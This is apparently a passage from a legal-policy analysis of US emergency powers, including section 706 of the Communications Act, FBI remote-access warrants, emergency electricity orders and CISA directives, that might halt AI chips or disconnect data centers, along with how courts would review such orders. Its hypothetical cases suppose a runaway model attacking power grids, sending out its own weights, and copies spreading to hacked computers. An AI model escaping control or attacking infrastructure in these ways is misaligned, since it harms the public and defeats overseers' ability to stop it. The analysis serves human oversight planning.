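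### What the President can close, and when

The section appears in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, which covers telecommunications, under the heading "War powers of President." Three of its subsections could affect a data center. In the table, "FCC" stands for the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone service.

| Subsection | Trigger | What it covers | What the President may do | Time limit |
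|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A war in which the United States is engaged | Messages that a carrier transmits | Give chosen messages priority | The end of the war |
| (c) | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or "other national emergency," or a need to preserve US neutrality | Radio stations, and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation | Suspend or amend FCC rules; close the station or device and remove its equipment; let a federal department use or control it | None stated |
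| (d) | A proclamation of a "state or threat of war involving the United States" | Any facility or station for wire communication | The same | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |

Under both (c) and (d), the President must also consider the step necessary for national security or defense.

The two closure powers have very different triggers. A President could declare a national emergency over a runaway AI model and use subsection (c) the same day. But nearly every large data center relies on fiber-optic cable, which falls under subsection (d). To use that subsection, the President must proclaim a state or threat of war. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, missed this condition when he wrote in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* that the "interest of the national security" was enough to close telephone and internet networks.

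The Act does not define war or a threat of war, and courts have given Presidents wide latitude to decide when one exists. In 1918 Congress let President Woodrow Wilson take over the country's telephone lines, and South Dakota sued over the rates the government then set. The Supreme Court ruled for the government in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). It held that whether the President had abused a power granted by Congress involved "considerations which are beyond the reach of judicial power," a passage quoted in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*. If courts followed that decision today, they would be unlikely to second-guess a proclamation that war threatened. They would still decide for themselves whether the section covers a given machine, and a halt order would be most vulnerable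 on that question.

The Act lets Congress end the wire power early by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the President. This provision is probably void, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot change legal rights without giving the President a chance to veto. If the President relied on a national emergency under subsection (c), its power would end with the emergency.

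An order could go out quickly because Executive Order 13618 already delegates most of the section's powers to the director of the White House science office, who can use them once the President has made the necessary proclamation. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000 under the section, much lighter than the penalties under IEEPA. An individual faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

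### How Presidents have used the power

The radio power predates the Communications Act. President Wilson used the Radio Act of 1912 to put the nation's radio stations under the Navy during the First World War. Congress carried the power over into the 1934 Act, and on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt used it to authorize the Defense Communications Board to allocate radio frequencies and facilities for military use. The board could take over or close a station only if this was "essential to national defense and security and the successful conduct of the war."

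That order could not cover telephone and telegraph lines, because the 1934 Act let the President close only radio stations. Congress extended the power to wire facilities by adding subsection (d) on January 26, 1942, and Roosevelt extended the board's authority to them that March. President Truman abolished the board in February 1947. In July Congress declared the war over for the purposes of section 706, after which the wire power could last no more than six months.

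Roosevelt's orders contradict some recent accounts of section 706. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* states that subsection (c) has never been used, and Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, makes the same claim about the whole section in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed*. But the orders concerned communications equipment in a declared war, and no President has used section 706 to shut down a computer.

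### Whether a server is a "device"

The simplest way to apply subsection (c) to AI chips is to call each server a "device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations," since all electronics emit some radiation when they run. The law professor David Opderbeck observed in *Cybersecurity and Executive Power* (2012) that those words would literally cover anything powered by electricity. But the phrase appears in the clause that lets the President suspend or amend FCC rules, so Opderbeck concluded that Congress meant broadcast equipment the government already regulated.

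Changing the FCC's rules would be a poor way to halt AI chips. The FCC limits the stray radio noise that computers emit, and a President might try to tighten those limits until no AI server could meet them. But subsection (g) forbids any amendment that the FCC could not lawfully make. The FCC's power over such equipment exists to prevent radio interference and does not extend to banning computers because they run dangerous software.

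The power to close a device is separate and has two technical conditions. The device must be able to emit radiation "between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles" (10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz) and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles." A server meets the frequency condition because AI chips run at clock speeds of roughly one to three gigahertz and leak some radiation at those frequencies.

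By a rough calculation, servers do not meet the navigation condition. For equipment sold to businesses, the FCC caps stray emissions above 960 megahertz at 300 microvolts per meter, measured ten meters away. Five miles is about 800 times farther, and field strength falls in proportion to distance, so a server emitting at the cap would produce less than half a microvolt per meter at five miles. The radio beacons that guide aircraft are designed to deliver about 90 microvolts per meter. A hall full of servers emits more than a single server does, but the servers' emissions are not synchronized, and steel racks and walls block much of them.

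Congress added the five-mile condition to exclude equipment of this kind. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Authority To Control Radio Television In Case Of War* (1950) reported that in December 1950 Truman asked for authority to stop enemy aircraft from steering by American broadcast signals. The military's proposal also covered other devices whose radiation could guide a plane or missile, which alarmed manufacturers. Broadcasting Telecasting's *Signal Control* (1951) reported that David Smith of the electronics company Philco, speaking for radio and television makers, warned senators against giving the FCC so much authority that it would "control everything you do." He suggested covering only devices whose radiation carried more than half a mile. The Senate committee considered limits of five, ten and 50 miles, and the law passed in October 1951 set the limit at five.

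*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that subsection (c) might apply to computers running AI systems "capable of aiding navigation," but it doubts that courts would accept the argument and rates the subsection "unlikely to be used" for overseeing AI. Under the statute, the radiating device itself must be the aid. If software that gives directions were enough, every smartphone in the country would qualify, but in 1951 Congress was worried about bombers homing in on a signal.

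### Whether a data center is a wire facility

The better argument relies on subsection (d), which the memorandum does not examine. That subsection lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication," and the Act defines wire communication broadly. The definition in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* covers sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire or cable, as well as the facilities, apparatus and services incidental to sending them, including the receipt and forwarding of messages.

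This language plainly covers the fiber-optic lines that run to a data center and the carrier's equipment at the other end. It probably also covers the routers inside the data center that pass traffic to and from those lines. Many large cloud companies own some of the cable they use, but that would not exempt them, because subsection (d) is not limited to telephone companies.

Extending the definition to the chips is much harder. The government could argue that a data center exists to receive questions over a cable and send back answers, so its servers are apparatus incidental to communication. The operator would reply that the accelerators do the calculations that come between receiving a question and sending an answer. By the government's logic, a bank that takes orders by telephone would be a telephone facility. Some AI work, such as a training run on data already stored in the building,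 involves hardly any outside communication.

The government could make a narrower argument about the cables inside the data center. The accelerators in a large training run must continually exchange results over high-speed links. Those links carry signals by wire from one point to another, so they literally fit the Act's definition of wire communication. Closing them would stop the run, although a single server could still run many finished models. But the Act regulates communication between people and places, and a court would probably treat the internal network as part of a computer. The major questions doctrine would give the court another reason to do so if the order affected much of the industry.

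An order under subsection (d) would therefore most likely cut the data center off from the network. This would end an attack on other computers and keep a model from sending out its own weights. But the operator's staff also use the network to manage the machines, so cutting every line could force them to go to the building to shut down the chips. The government should let the operator cancel the dangerous job before the carrier cuts the connection, or leave one management line open if the operator can keep the AI system off it.

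The priority power in subsection (a) would do even less. Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher and former FCC official, warns in an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that a President could use it to slow traffic to data centers by putting other messages first. Slower traffic would not affect a computation that needs no outside data. The power also applies only during a war and only to a "carrier." The FCC has repeatedly tried to treat internet providers as carriers, but a federal appeals court rejected its latest attempt in January 2025.

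### The kill switch debate

Most people who read section 706 broadly are worried about its use against the internet, and they have a good case. The debate began when Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2009. The bill would have let the President declare a cybersecurity emergency and order "the limitation or shutdown of Internet traffic" to compromised government or critical infrastructure networks. It set no time limit and provided for no review by Congress or the courts. Critics called it an internet kill switch, and a revised version replaced the power with emergency response plans that the government would draw up after public comment.

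In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a different bill with broad emergency powers. When it drew the same criticism, they answered that the President already had a kill switch. Their committee's report, quoted at length in Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, stated that section 706 lets the President take over wire communications and, "if the President so chooses, shut a network down." On this view, the bill would limit an existing power by allowing milder measures. None of these bills became law.

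The committee's report is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1942, since a single committee wrote it 68 years later to defend a bill. It still matters for a halt order because the committee, though it supported a broad reading, thought it unclear whether the President could direct "a company outside of the communications sector," such as a power plant. An AI developer that runs its own data center would argue that it is also outside that sector. It could add that Congress has debated a shutdown power and declined to enact one, the kind of history that counted against Truman in *Youngstown*. The government would answer that the sponsors dropped the shutdown language partly because they thought it unnecessary.

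In his kill switch article, which also predates modern AI, Opderbeck pointed out that people who wanted the FCC to regulate internet providers might be unknowingly strengthening the President's emergency powers, because some of those powers depend on what the FCC can regulate. The 2025 appeals court ruling weakens that connection, but the power to close a wire facility does not depend on FCC rules. Opderbeck concluded that Congress should explicitly define and limit the power. He proposed considering which layer of the network an order would affect and what kind of measure it would impose. Those criteria would also be a sensible way to distinguish cutting a cable from stopping a chip.

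Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the FCC, also warned that a President could use the 1942 wording to shut down the internet, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. Joyce thinks the greater danger is that a President could threaten a shutdown to make carriers block unwelcome content. These warnings do not contradict the memorandum's "unlikely to be used," because they concern networks, whereas the memorandum considers licensing AI development. Section 706 gives the President strong power over cables and antennas but little over computers.

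### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The government also has a procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for officials and mobile carriers to shut down cellular service, for instance to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. A federal body for emergency communications planning adopted it in 2006. After the London transport bombings of July 2005, authorities had cut service in four New York tunnels without first telling the carriers or the public, which caused confusion.

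Under the procedure, a state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security decides that a shutdown is necessary. A federal coordinating center then checks that the request is genuine, asks the official a set of questions about why the shutdown is needed, and notifies the carriers in the area. The center follows similar steps to restore service. The shutdown can cover a single tunnel or an entire metropolitan area.

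This outline of the procedure is public, but the full text is not. In August 2011 San Francisco's subway system turned off cell service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, later requested the procedure from the Department of Homeland Security under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued in 2013. In November 2013 a district judge ordered the department to release it. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed in February 2015, accepting that publication could endanger lives by helping someone interfere with a shutdown during a bomb threat. It sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the department could release parts of the document. The Supreme Court declined to hear the group's appeal in January 2016.

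Procedure 303 would have almost no effect on a data center, which does not depend on cell towers. It is more useful as a model for a chip halt, because a cloud company's night staff would also need a way to confirm that an order was real. But the government calls the process voluntary, so it is not a precedent for forcing a company to comply. A similar procedure for AI chips would fit well within a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the DPA. The 2015 ruling suggests that the government could keep much of the procedure secret, which would protect it from attackers but make it hard for outsiders to judge whether it was safe or fair.

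### The 2020 reform bill

In 2020 a bipartisan group in the House proposed limits on section 706. Under the bill, as the office of its lead sponsor, Representative Anna Eshoo, explained in *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, the President could act only against "an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security," and only by the least restrictive means. The President would have to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. The action would lapse after 48 hours unless three-fifths of each house approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party.

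Those limits would still have allowed a short emergency halt. A President could have cut off a data center on Friday evening and kept it offline until Sunday without a vote, which might have been long enough for technicians to shut down the chips on site. Without approval from Congress, the President could not have repeated the order unless the circumstances were completely different. A company that complied would have been immune from lawsuits. The current section gives that protection only to carriers that follow priority orders under subsection (a), so a company that closed a customer's connection under subsection (d) would have to rely on other defenses.

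Eshoo's office also acknowledged in a one-page summary that nobody can simply shut down the internet, because it is decentralized by design. That September, Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a separate bill to amend the section, according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*. Neither bill passed. When an interviewer asked Conaty in 2025 whether anyone was trying to reform the law, he said he was "not aware of any voice," according to GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025).

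### Case A: a foreign-controlled system on rented chips

If a foreign government is using rented chips in a data center to attack American networks, the President could proclaim a threat of war and order carriers to disconnect the data center. This would stop the attack and cut the foreign controllers off from their system. A criminal gang would be harder to describe as a threat of war, even if it did as much damage.

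An IEEPA order to the cloud operator would usually be better than a Section 706 order to the carriers, because it would stop the job without disconnecting the other customers in the building. Section 706 would be most useful if the operator refused to cooperate or could not tell which customer was responsible, because the carriers could still cut the connection. Under Section 706, the government also would not have to show who had a legal interest in the chips. The section lacks IEEPA's exception for informational materials, which defeated the TikTok bans, although the First Amendment would still apply.

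### Case B: an American company's own model

In a national emergency, subsection (c) would let the President close only the data center's radio equipment, such as a satellite dish or a microwave link. The President could close its fiber-optic lines only under subsection (d), which requires a war or the threat of one.

If an out-of-control model attacked another country's power grid and that country threatened to retaliate, the President could truthfully proclaim a threat of war involving the United States. Unlike IEEPA, section 706(d) does not require the danger to come from abroad, so the President could then isolate the data center even if the company objected.

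Subsection (d) also lets a federal department take control of a wire facility if the government pays the owner for its use. If a court accepted that the whole data center was such a facility, officials could enter it and turn off the chips themselves, which the DPA no longer allows. But this is the weakest reading of the statute. On the more likely reading, officials would control only the communications lines and equipment, and the company could leave its servers running.

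### Case C: a copy on American chips abroad

The closure powers do not extend to a data center in another country, no matter who designed its chips. During a war or the threat of one, the President could close the American end of an undersea cable or order American networks to stop carrying the foreign operator's traffic. This would make it harder for the copy to attack computers in the United States, but the operator could route its traffic through a third country, and the copy could still reach the rest of the world.

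An order aimed at one operator would do less harm than closing a cable that millions of other people use. But the government would have to update the order as the operator moved to new addresses and providers, and the chips would keep computing throughout.

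## Court warrants, electricity orders and directives to federal agencies

The statutes covered so far mostly let officials give orders to companies. With a search and seizure warrant, FBI agents can enter a data center and stop a machine themselves, and sometimes they can reach it over the internet. Under two other narrow powers, the Energy Department can issue emergency orders about electricity, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can make civilian federal agencies disconnect equipment. None of these powers requires a declaration under the National Emergencies Act.

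| Power | Who decides | Fastest realistic time | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 | A federal judge, usually a magistrate judge, at the government's request | An hour or two | Property in the United States that is connected with a crime |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Secretary of Energy | The same day | Owners and operators of electrical facilities |
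| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The Secretary of Energy, after a written determination by the President | The same day | Owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure |
| CISA emergency directive | The director of CISA, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | The same day | Civilian federal agencies |

### How the FBI changes software on private computers

To get a warrant, an agent swears to a written account of the facts, and the judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. The judge can approve the request by telephone. Rule 41 defines property to include information, so agents can seize software as well as machines.

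A judge can ordinarily authorize searches only in the judge's own district. Since December 2016, the rule has also allowed warrants for remote access to computers elsewhere if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if the government is investigating hackers who damaged computers in five or more districts.

The FBI relied on the second provision in April 2021. Hackers had broken into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Microsoft attributed the first attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published a warning on March 2. In an affidavit included in the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent wrote that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove the shells themselves. The FBI had the passwords to the shells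 and proposed to copy each shell, then send a command through it that would make the server delete it.

The FBI first tested the command on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code. In its warrant application, it requested 14 days of access, starting on April 9, and permission to wait up to 30 days before telling the owners. On April 13 the Justice Department announced that the operation had removed shells from hundreds of computers.

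Later operations reached more computers or made more changes to them. In January 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of hundreds of small-office and home routers that Russian military intelligence controlled, according to the Justice Department. Agents also changed the routers' firewall rules to keep the Russians out, and the owners could reverse those changes. Between August 2024 and January 2025 the FBI used nine warrants to delete PlugX, malware linked to Chinese state-backed hackers, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

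### Whether agents can seize a running AI

These operations show that judges will let the FBI alter software on thousands of private machines without asking the owners. But the owners had no use for the malware, and their machines kept working after the FBI removed it. The Exchange warrant did not authorize any other change to the servers' functions, and Lawfare noted that agents did not read or copy the servers' other contents. Stopping an AI system, by contrast, could deprive a company of the main use of very expensive equipment. The precedents are also untested, because judges issue such warrants after hearing only from the government.

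The wording of the remote-access provision is another difficulty. It lets agents "search electronic storage media" and "seize or copy electronically stored information." Copying a model's weights fits those words, but a command to stop computing takes nothing away. The government could cite *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which the Supreme Court defined a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. It could also argue that a model used for hacking is property used in a crime. A company would reply that the Court's definition protects owners against the government and does not expand what Rule 41 authorizes.

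The closest precedent for a remote stop command came from a civil case. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the servers criminals used to control Coreflood, a network of infected computers. The government's server then sent infected machines a command to stop running the malware. The malware started again whenever a computer rebooted, so the server had to keep sending the command. The judge authorized this through a temporary restraining order, which suggests an injunction may suit a remote halt better than a warrant.

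Physical seizure avoids most of this argument. Because servers are tangible objects, a judge in the district where they are located can authorize agents to take the ones used in a crime, or to switch them off and seal them. Agents may keep seized property while they need it as evidence, so the halt could last for months. They may also take too much. In June 2011, FBI agents investigating one customer removed server equipment from a data center in Reston, Virginia, and unrelated websites went offline. Under the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders in support of their own jurisdiction, a judge might also order the operator to help agents find and stop the right machines.

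The need for a crime is a greater obstacle. The main hacking offense, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A), applies to a person who knowingly transmits code or commands and intentionally causes damage. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI system, so agents would have to connect its actions to a human offender. That is easy if a criminal is directing the system, but a developer that loses control by accident may have committed no crime.

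Agents can act without a warrant if lives are in immediate danger. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court let police enter a home without a warrant because they could see a fight in which someone was being hurt. By the same reasoning, agents with solid evidence that a model was about to cause deaths could probably enter the data center and cut its power. The exception lasts only as long as the danger, and officials may find it harder to show that an AI system threatens lives than to show the danger of a fight they can see.

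### Emergency electricity orders

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Secretary of Energy can require temporary connections between electrical facilities, as well as the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy." The Secretary can use this power during a war or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, facilities, fuel or water, "or other causes," and can act without notice or a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it.

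For decades the government seldom used this power. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025) lists 16 events that led to orders between 2000 and May 2025, 11 of them caused by weather. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 51 numbered orders for that year as of November 13. Many of them kept aging power plants available. Another 13, not counting extensions, let grid operators call on backup generators. The department began doing this in January, explicitly naming data centers.

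The May order covered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and in Washington, D.C. During a heat wave, PJM asked on May 17 for authority to make data centers run on their own generators instead of grid power. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) granted it the next day and expired on May 20. PJM could use the authority only as a last resort before or during a Level 3 alert. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* explains that rolling blackouts may occur at that level. The order exempted generators serving critical needs, such as those at hospitals and defense facilities.

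The order is a precedent for quickly directing the use of equipment inside private data centers. But it was meant to free grid power for other customers while the data centers supplied their own, so the chips could keep running.

### Whether a utility could be told to cut off a data center

Section 202(c) does not mention disconnecting customers, but the government could argue that the power to require deliveries that "best meet the emergency" includes the power to redirect electricity away from a dangerous customer. The Congressional Research Service gave this argument some support in 2025, when it wrote that the section let the department temporarily require "almost any change" to the electricity system.

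The department's own rules are less helpful. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (1981) defines an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electricity. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, then narrowed the power in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (September 11, 2026). The department had ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, although state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved its closure. The court held that the department may use the section only when it can show that a shortage of electricity threatens serious harm and that the problem is too urgent to leave to the states.

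Under that ruling, an AI system attacking hospitals would not create an electricity emergency, but one shutting down power plants might. Even then, the department would have to persuade a court that "delivery" includes withholding power, and the judges described the section as a way to order connections and the supply of electricity. The ruling may not be final, because a coalition led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider it, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. On November 13, the department issued a new order for the same plant.

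In a real electricity shortage, grid operators can cut off customers without a federal order, because mandatory reliability standards require them to plan for it. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers, including data centers, to have equipment that can cut their power during such an emergency. That equipment could make a halt easier to carry out, but the law allows its use to protect the grid, not to stop dangerous computing.

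Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is a better basis for cutting off a data center. The President must first determine in writing that there is a grid security emergency, which the U.S. Code defines to include an imminent "malicious act using electronic communication" that could disrupt devices or networks essential to a reliable grid. The Secretary of Energy may then order emergency measures to protect or restore the grid, and the statute does not limit those measures to supplying power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, such an order can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure in the United States.

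If an AI system were attacking the grid from a data center, the Secretary could plausibly order the local utility to disconnect the building. The Secretary could also order the data center to stop the job, on the theory that it is a "user" of the infrastructure that supplies its power. A court might more readily accept the order to the utility, because the section clearly covers utilities but the meaning of "user" is uncertain. An order would expire within 15 days, according to Utility Dive, though the Secretary could reissue it with the President's authorization. If the utility disconnected the building, officials would still need to stop its backup generators.

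### Directives to federal agencies

CISA's emergency directives come closest to a routine federal power to have equipment switched off, but they apply only to the government's own systems. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3553(h), the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, can order the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" on an information system in response to a substantial security threat, whether confirmed or reasonably suspected.

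On December 13, 2020, the public learned that hackers had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network management software. That night CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or power down affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day. In January 2024, CISA ordered agencies to apply temporary fixes for flaws that hackers were exploiting in Ivanti products that give employees remote access to office networks. On January 31, after hackers had found ways around the fixes, it gave agencies until the end of February 2 to disconnect the products.

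A directive can cover a system that a contractor runs for an agency, so a cloud company might have to stop an agency's AI service. It does not cover national security systems or those of the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and it does not bind private companies. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed its tainted software, and CISA could only urge the private ones to disconnect it. Many companies follow such advice because they face the same threat, but a developer that denied its model was dangerous would have no duty to follow it.

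### Case A: a foreign-controlled system on rented chips

A warrant would work well in Case A if the foreign customer was committing a crime. Agents could serve it on the American cloud operator and stop the job or seize the servers. They would not have to prove that the customer was foreign or working for a government, so a warrant suits cases where the suspect is a criminal gang or officials do not know who rented the chips. An IEEPA order would be better if the customer kept opening new accounts, because sanctions cover the customer, while a warrant covers particular property.

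Section 215A would be useful only if the system threatened the grid. A CISA directive could protect federal networks from the attack but could not make the operator stop it.

### Case B: an American company's own model

The warrant power is weakest when the company has made an honest mistake. If the company knew that its model was breaking into other computers and left it running, prosecutors could argue that the company now intended the damage. A judge would need only probable cause, not proof, and might accept that argument for a short seizure.

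Section 215A does not require a crime or a foreign connection, so it could fill part of the gap if the model was attacking the grid. The company would argue that a malfunctioning model cannot commit a "malicious act," a phrase that seems to imply that someone intends harm. The government would answer that the attack has the same effect on the grid whether or not a person ordered it. A court reviewing an order during a blackout would probably be receptive to that answer, but the question is new. If the model threatened something else, the electricity powers would be of little use, and a CISA directive would only require federal agencies to stop using the model.

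### Case C: a copy on American chips abroad

A US warrant does not authorize the FBI to seize servers in another country. The FBI would have to ask the foreign government to act under its own law, as it often does when criminals keep servers abroad. A friendly government that shared the concern could send police to the data center within hours, but a formal request for legal assistance can take months.

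The remote-access rule would be much more useful if the copy spread to hacked computers in the United States. The new copies would resemble the malware in the Exchange and PlugX operations, and the computers' owners would probably want them gone. The FBI could ask for one warrant to delete them from computers in many districts, provided it could find them and had a way to send the command. But the original copy abroad would still be running and could spread again.

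The Energy Department cannot order a foreign utility to disconnect a data center. It could restrict exports of American electricity to Canada or Mexico, but that would affect a whole region to reach one data center. CISA could only direct federal agencies to block the copy's traffic.

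## Court review of a halt order

A judge has to approve a warrant before agents can act on it, but reviews other kinds of halt order only if someone sues. The company stops the chips, then asks a court to let it restart them, and the halt may be over before the court rules.

### Complying first and suing afterward

A company that thinks a halt order is unlawful could ignore it and, if prosecuted, argue that the order was invalid. Few would do so, because if the judge disagreed, executives could face up to 20 years in prison under IEEPA or the export control laws. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court wrote that it does not normally make plaintiffs "bet the farm" by breaking a rule before they can challenge it. A well-advised company would therefore stop the chips and sue the same day.

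The company that receives the order may not want to sue. If it complies, IEEPA and the DPA protect it from its customers' claims, so a cloud operator in Case A would lose only some rental income. The customer whose job stopped has more reason to sue. In Case B the operator's own business depends on the model, so it would probably be the most determined challenger.

### Who can sue, and in which court

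A plaintiff must show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the order caused and that a court can remedy. The operator and the customer would both have standing, and people less directly affected might too. TikTok's users won the *Marland* case, and a customer of Anthropic filed the one known suit over the June export order.

Foreign plaintiffs outside the United States generally cannot invoke the Constitution, so the foreign operator in Case C could argue only that the order violated a statute. A foreign customer in Case A has a stronger constitutional claim because it has a contract and data in the United States. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that an organization with a US office and a claim to a small bank account had due process rights. The same court held in 2002 that foreign governments have no due process rights.

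Most challenges would begin in a federal district court, whether in Washington, in the company's home district or where the chips are. Some statutes require a different court, and a suit filed in the wrong one can be dismissed. In 2025, two small businesses persuaded a Washington district judge that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed about the statute but ordered their suit dismissed because the judge lacked jurisdiction. It ruled against the tariffs in a companion case from the Court of International Trade, which has exclusive authority over tariff suits.

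### What a judge can grant

The company would first ask for a temporary restraining order. A judge can issue one within hours, in extreme cases before hearing from the government, and it lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. The company would then seek a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. For both, the judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm to the government, and what the public interest requires. A company that could recover its losses from the government later would struggle to show irreparable harm.

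Judges do not normally issue orders against the President personally, so the company would sue the officials who carry out the halt order, as the steel companies sued Secretary Sawyer.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about an executive order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that nationwide injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts, and that a judge may go only as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. This limit matters little if the government has halted only one operator. After an industry-wide halt, though, a company that won an injunction could restart its chips while its competitors' chips stayed off. A customer that won might regain access only to its own account.

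Plaintiffs can get around this limit by suing as a class or by asking the judge to vacate an agency's order, which cancels it for everyone. The Court expressly left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law under which people challenge most federal agency decisions, allows judges to vacate orders for everyone.

### How closely a judge would look

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside an agency's action if it exceeds the agency's statutory powers, violates the Constitution, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary and capricious." An action is arbitrary and capricious if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The judge ordinarily looks only at the record the agency had when it acted. If officials wrote a halt order in an hour, that record might be a few pages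 long.

The Act does not apply to every halt order, as the table shows.

| Basis for the order | Route to court | What the judge would decide |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | District court, under the Administrative Procedure Act if an agency issued the order | Whether the statute covers the order, and whether the agency had a reasonable basis for it |
| DPA Title I | The same | The same |
| Export control laws | District court, without the Administrative Procedure Act | Whether the order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute |
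| Section 706 of the Communications Act | District court, under the Administrative Procedure Act only if an agency issued the order | Whether the section covers the equipment, but probably not whether war really threatens |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | A rehearing request to the Energy Department, then a federal appeals court | Whether the statute covers the order, and whether substantial evidence supports the department's findings |
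| Warrant | A motion in the district where agents seized the property | Whether the seizure was lawful and whether the government still needs the property |

The DPA exempts its regulations from normal agency procedures but not from court review. A company could therefore argue that a halt directive was arbitrary as well as unauthorized. Under IEEPA, judges hardly question an emergency declaration and give the Treasury wide latitude in deciding whom to sanction, but they are much stricter about what the statute means.

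The electricity route is the slowest. Before going to court, a company has to ask the Energy Department for a rehearing, and the department has 30 days to respond. The D.C. Circuit's September 2026 ruling on the Michigan coal plant came about 16 months after the department first ordered the plant to stay open.

Court review also depends on who signs the order. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the President makes the findings and signs the halt order, a judge cannot review whether the decision was arbitrary. Courts disagree about whether the Act applies when an agency uses a power that the President has delegated to it. A government lawyer who expected a lawsuit would therefore want as much of the decision as possible to come from the President. That would not prevent all review. In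 the tariff case, the justices decided independently what IEEPA allowed, even though President Trump had imposed the tariffs himself.

### Suing over an export control letter

The export control statute, ECRA, gives the government its strongest protection from court review. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review do not apply to functions performed under ECRA. A company that received a letter like Anthropic's could appeal inside the Commerce Department, but it would have to obey the order during the appeal unless the department suspended it. In court, the company could make only two kinds of argument.

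A challenger could argue that the order violates the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee bring constitutional claims over his firing even though the statute left the decision to the agency's director. The Court held that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar such claims, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) contains no clear statement barring them.

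The other is that the order is *ultra vires*, or beyond the official's powers. *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how narrow this claim is. In 2020 the Commerce Department put a Chinese textile company on its Entity List, which restricts access to American goods, over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA did not allow the department to list a company for human rights abuses. Because of the exemption, the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear, specific and mandatory prohibition. It found the company unlikely to meet that test and refused an injunction.

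The Supreme Court made the test even harder to meet in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a dispute over a license to store nuclear waste. The majority compared an ultra vires claim to a "Hail Mary pass," a desperate long throw in football, and warned that such claims could become an easy way around the limits Congress places on court review.

Under this test, an official can misread the statute and still win. Even if a judge had concluded in June that using Fable 5 over the internet was not an export, Anthropic's customer would have needed to identify a specific prohibition that the letter violated. The best candidate was probably the process Congress prescribed for identifying emerging technologies.

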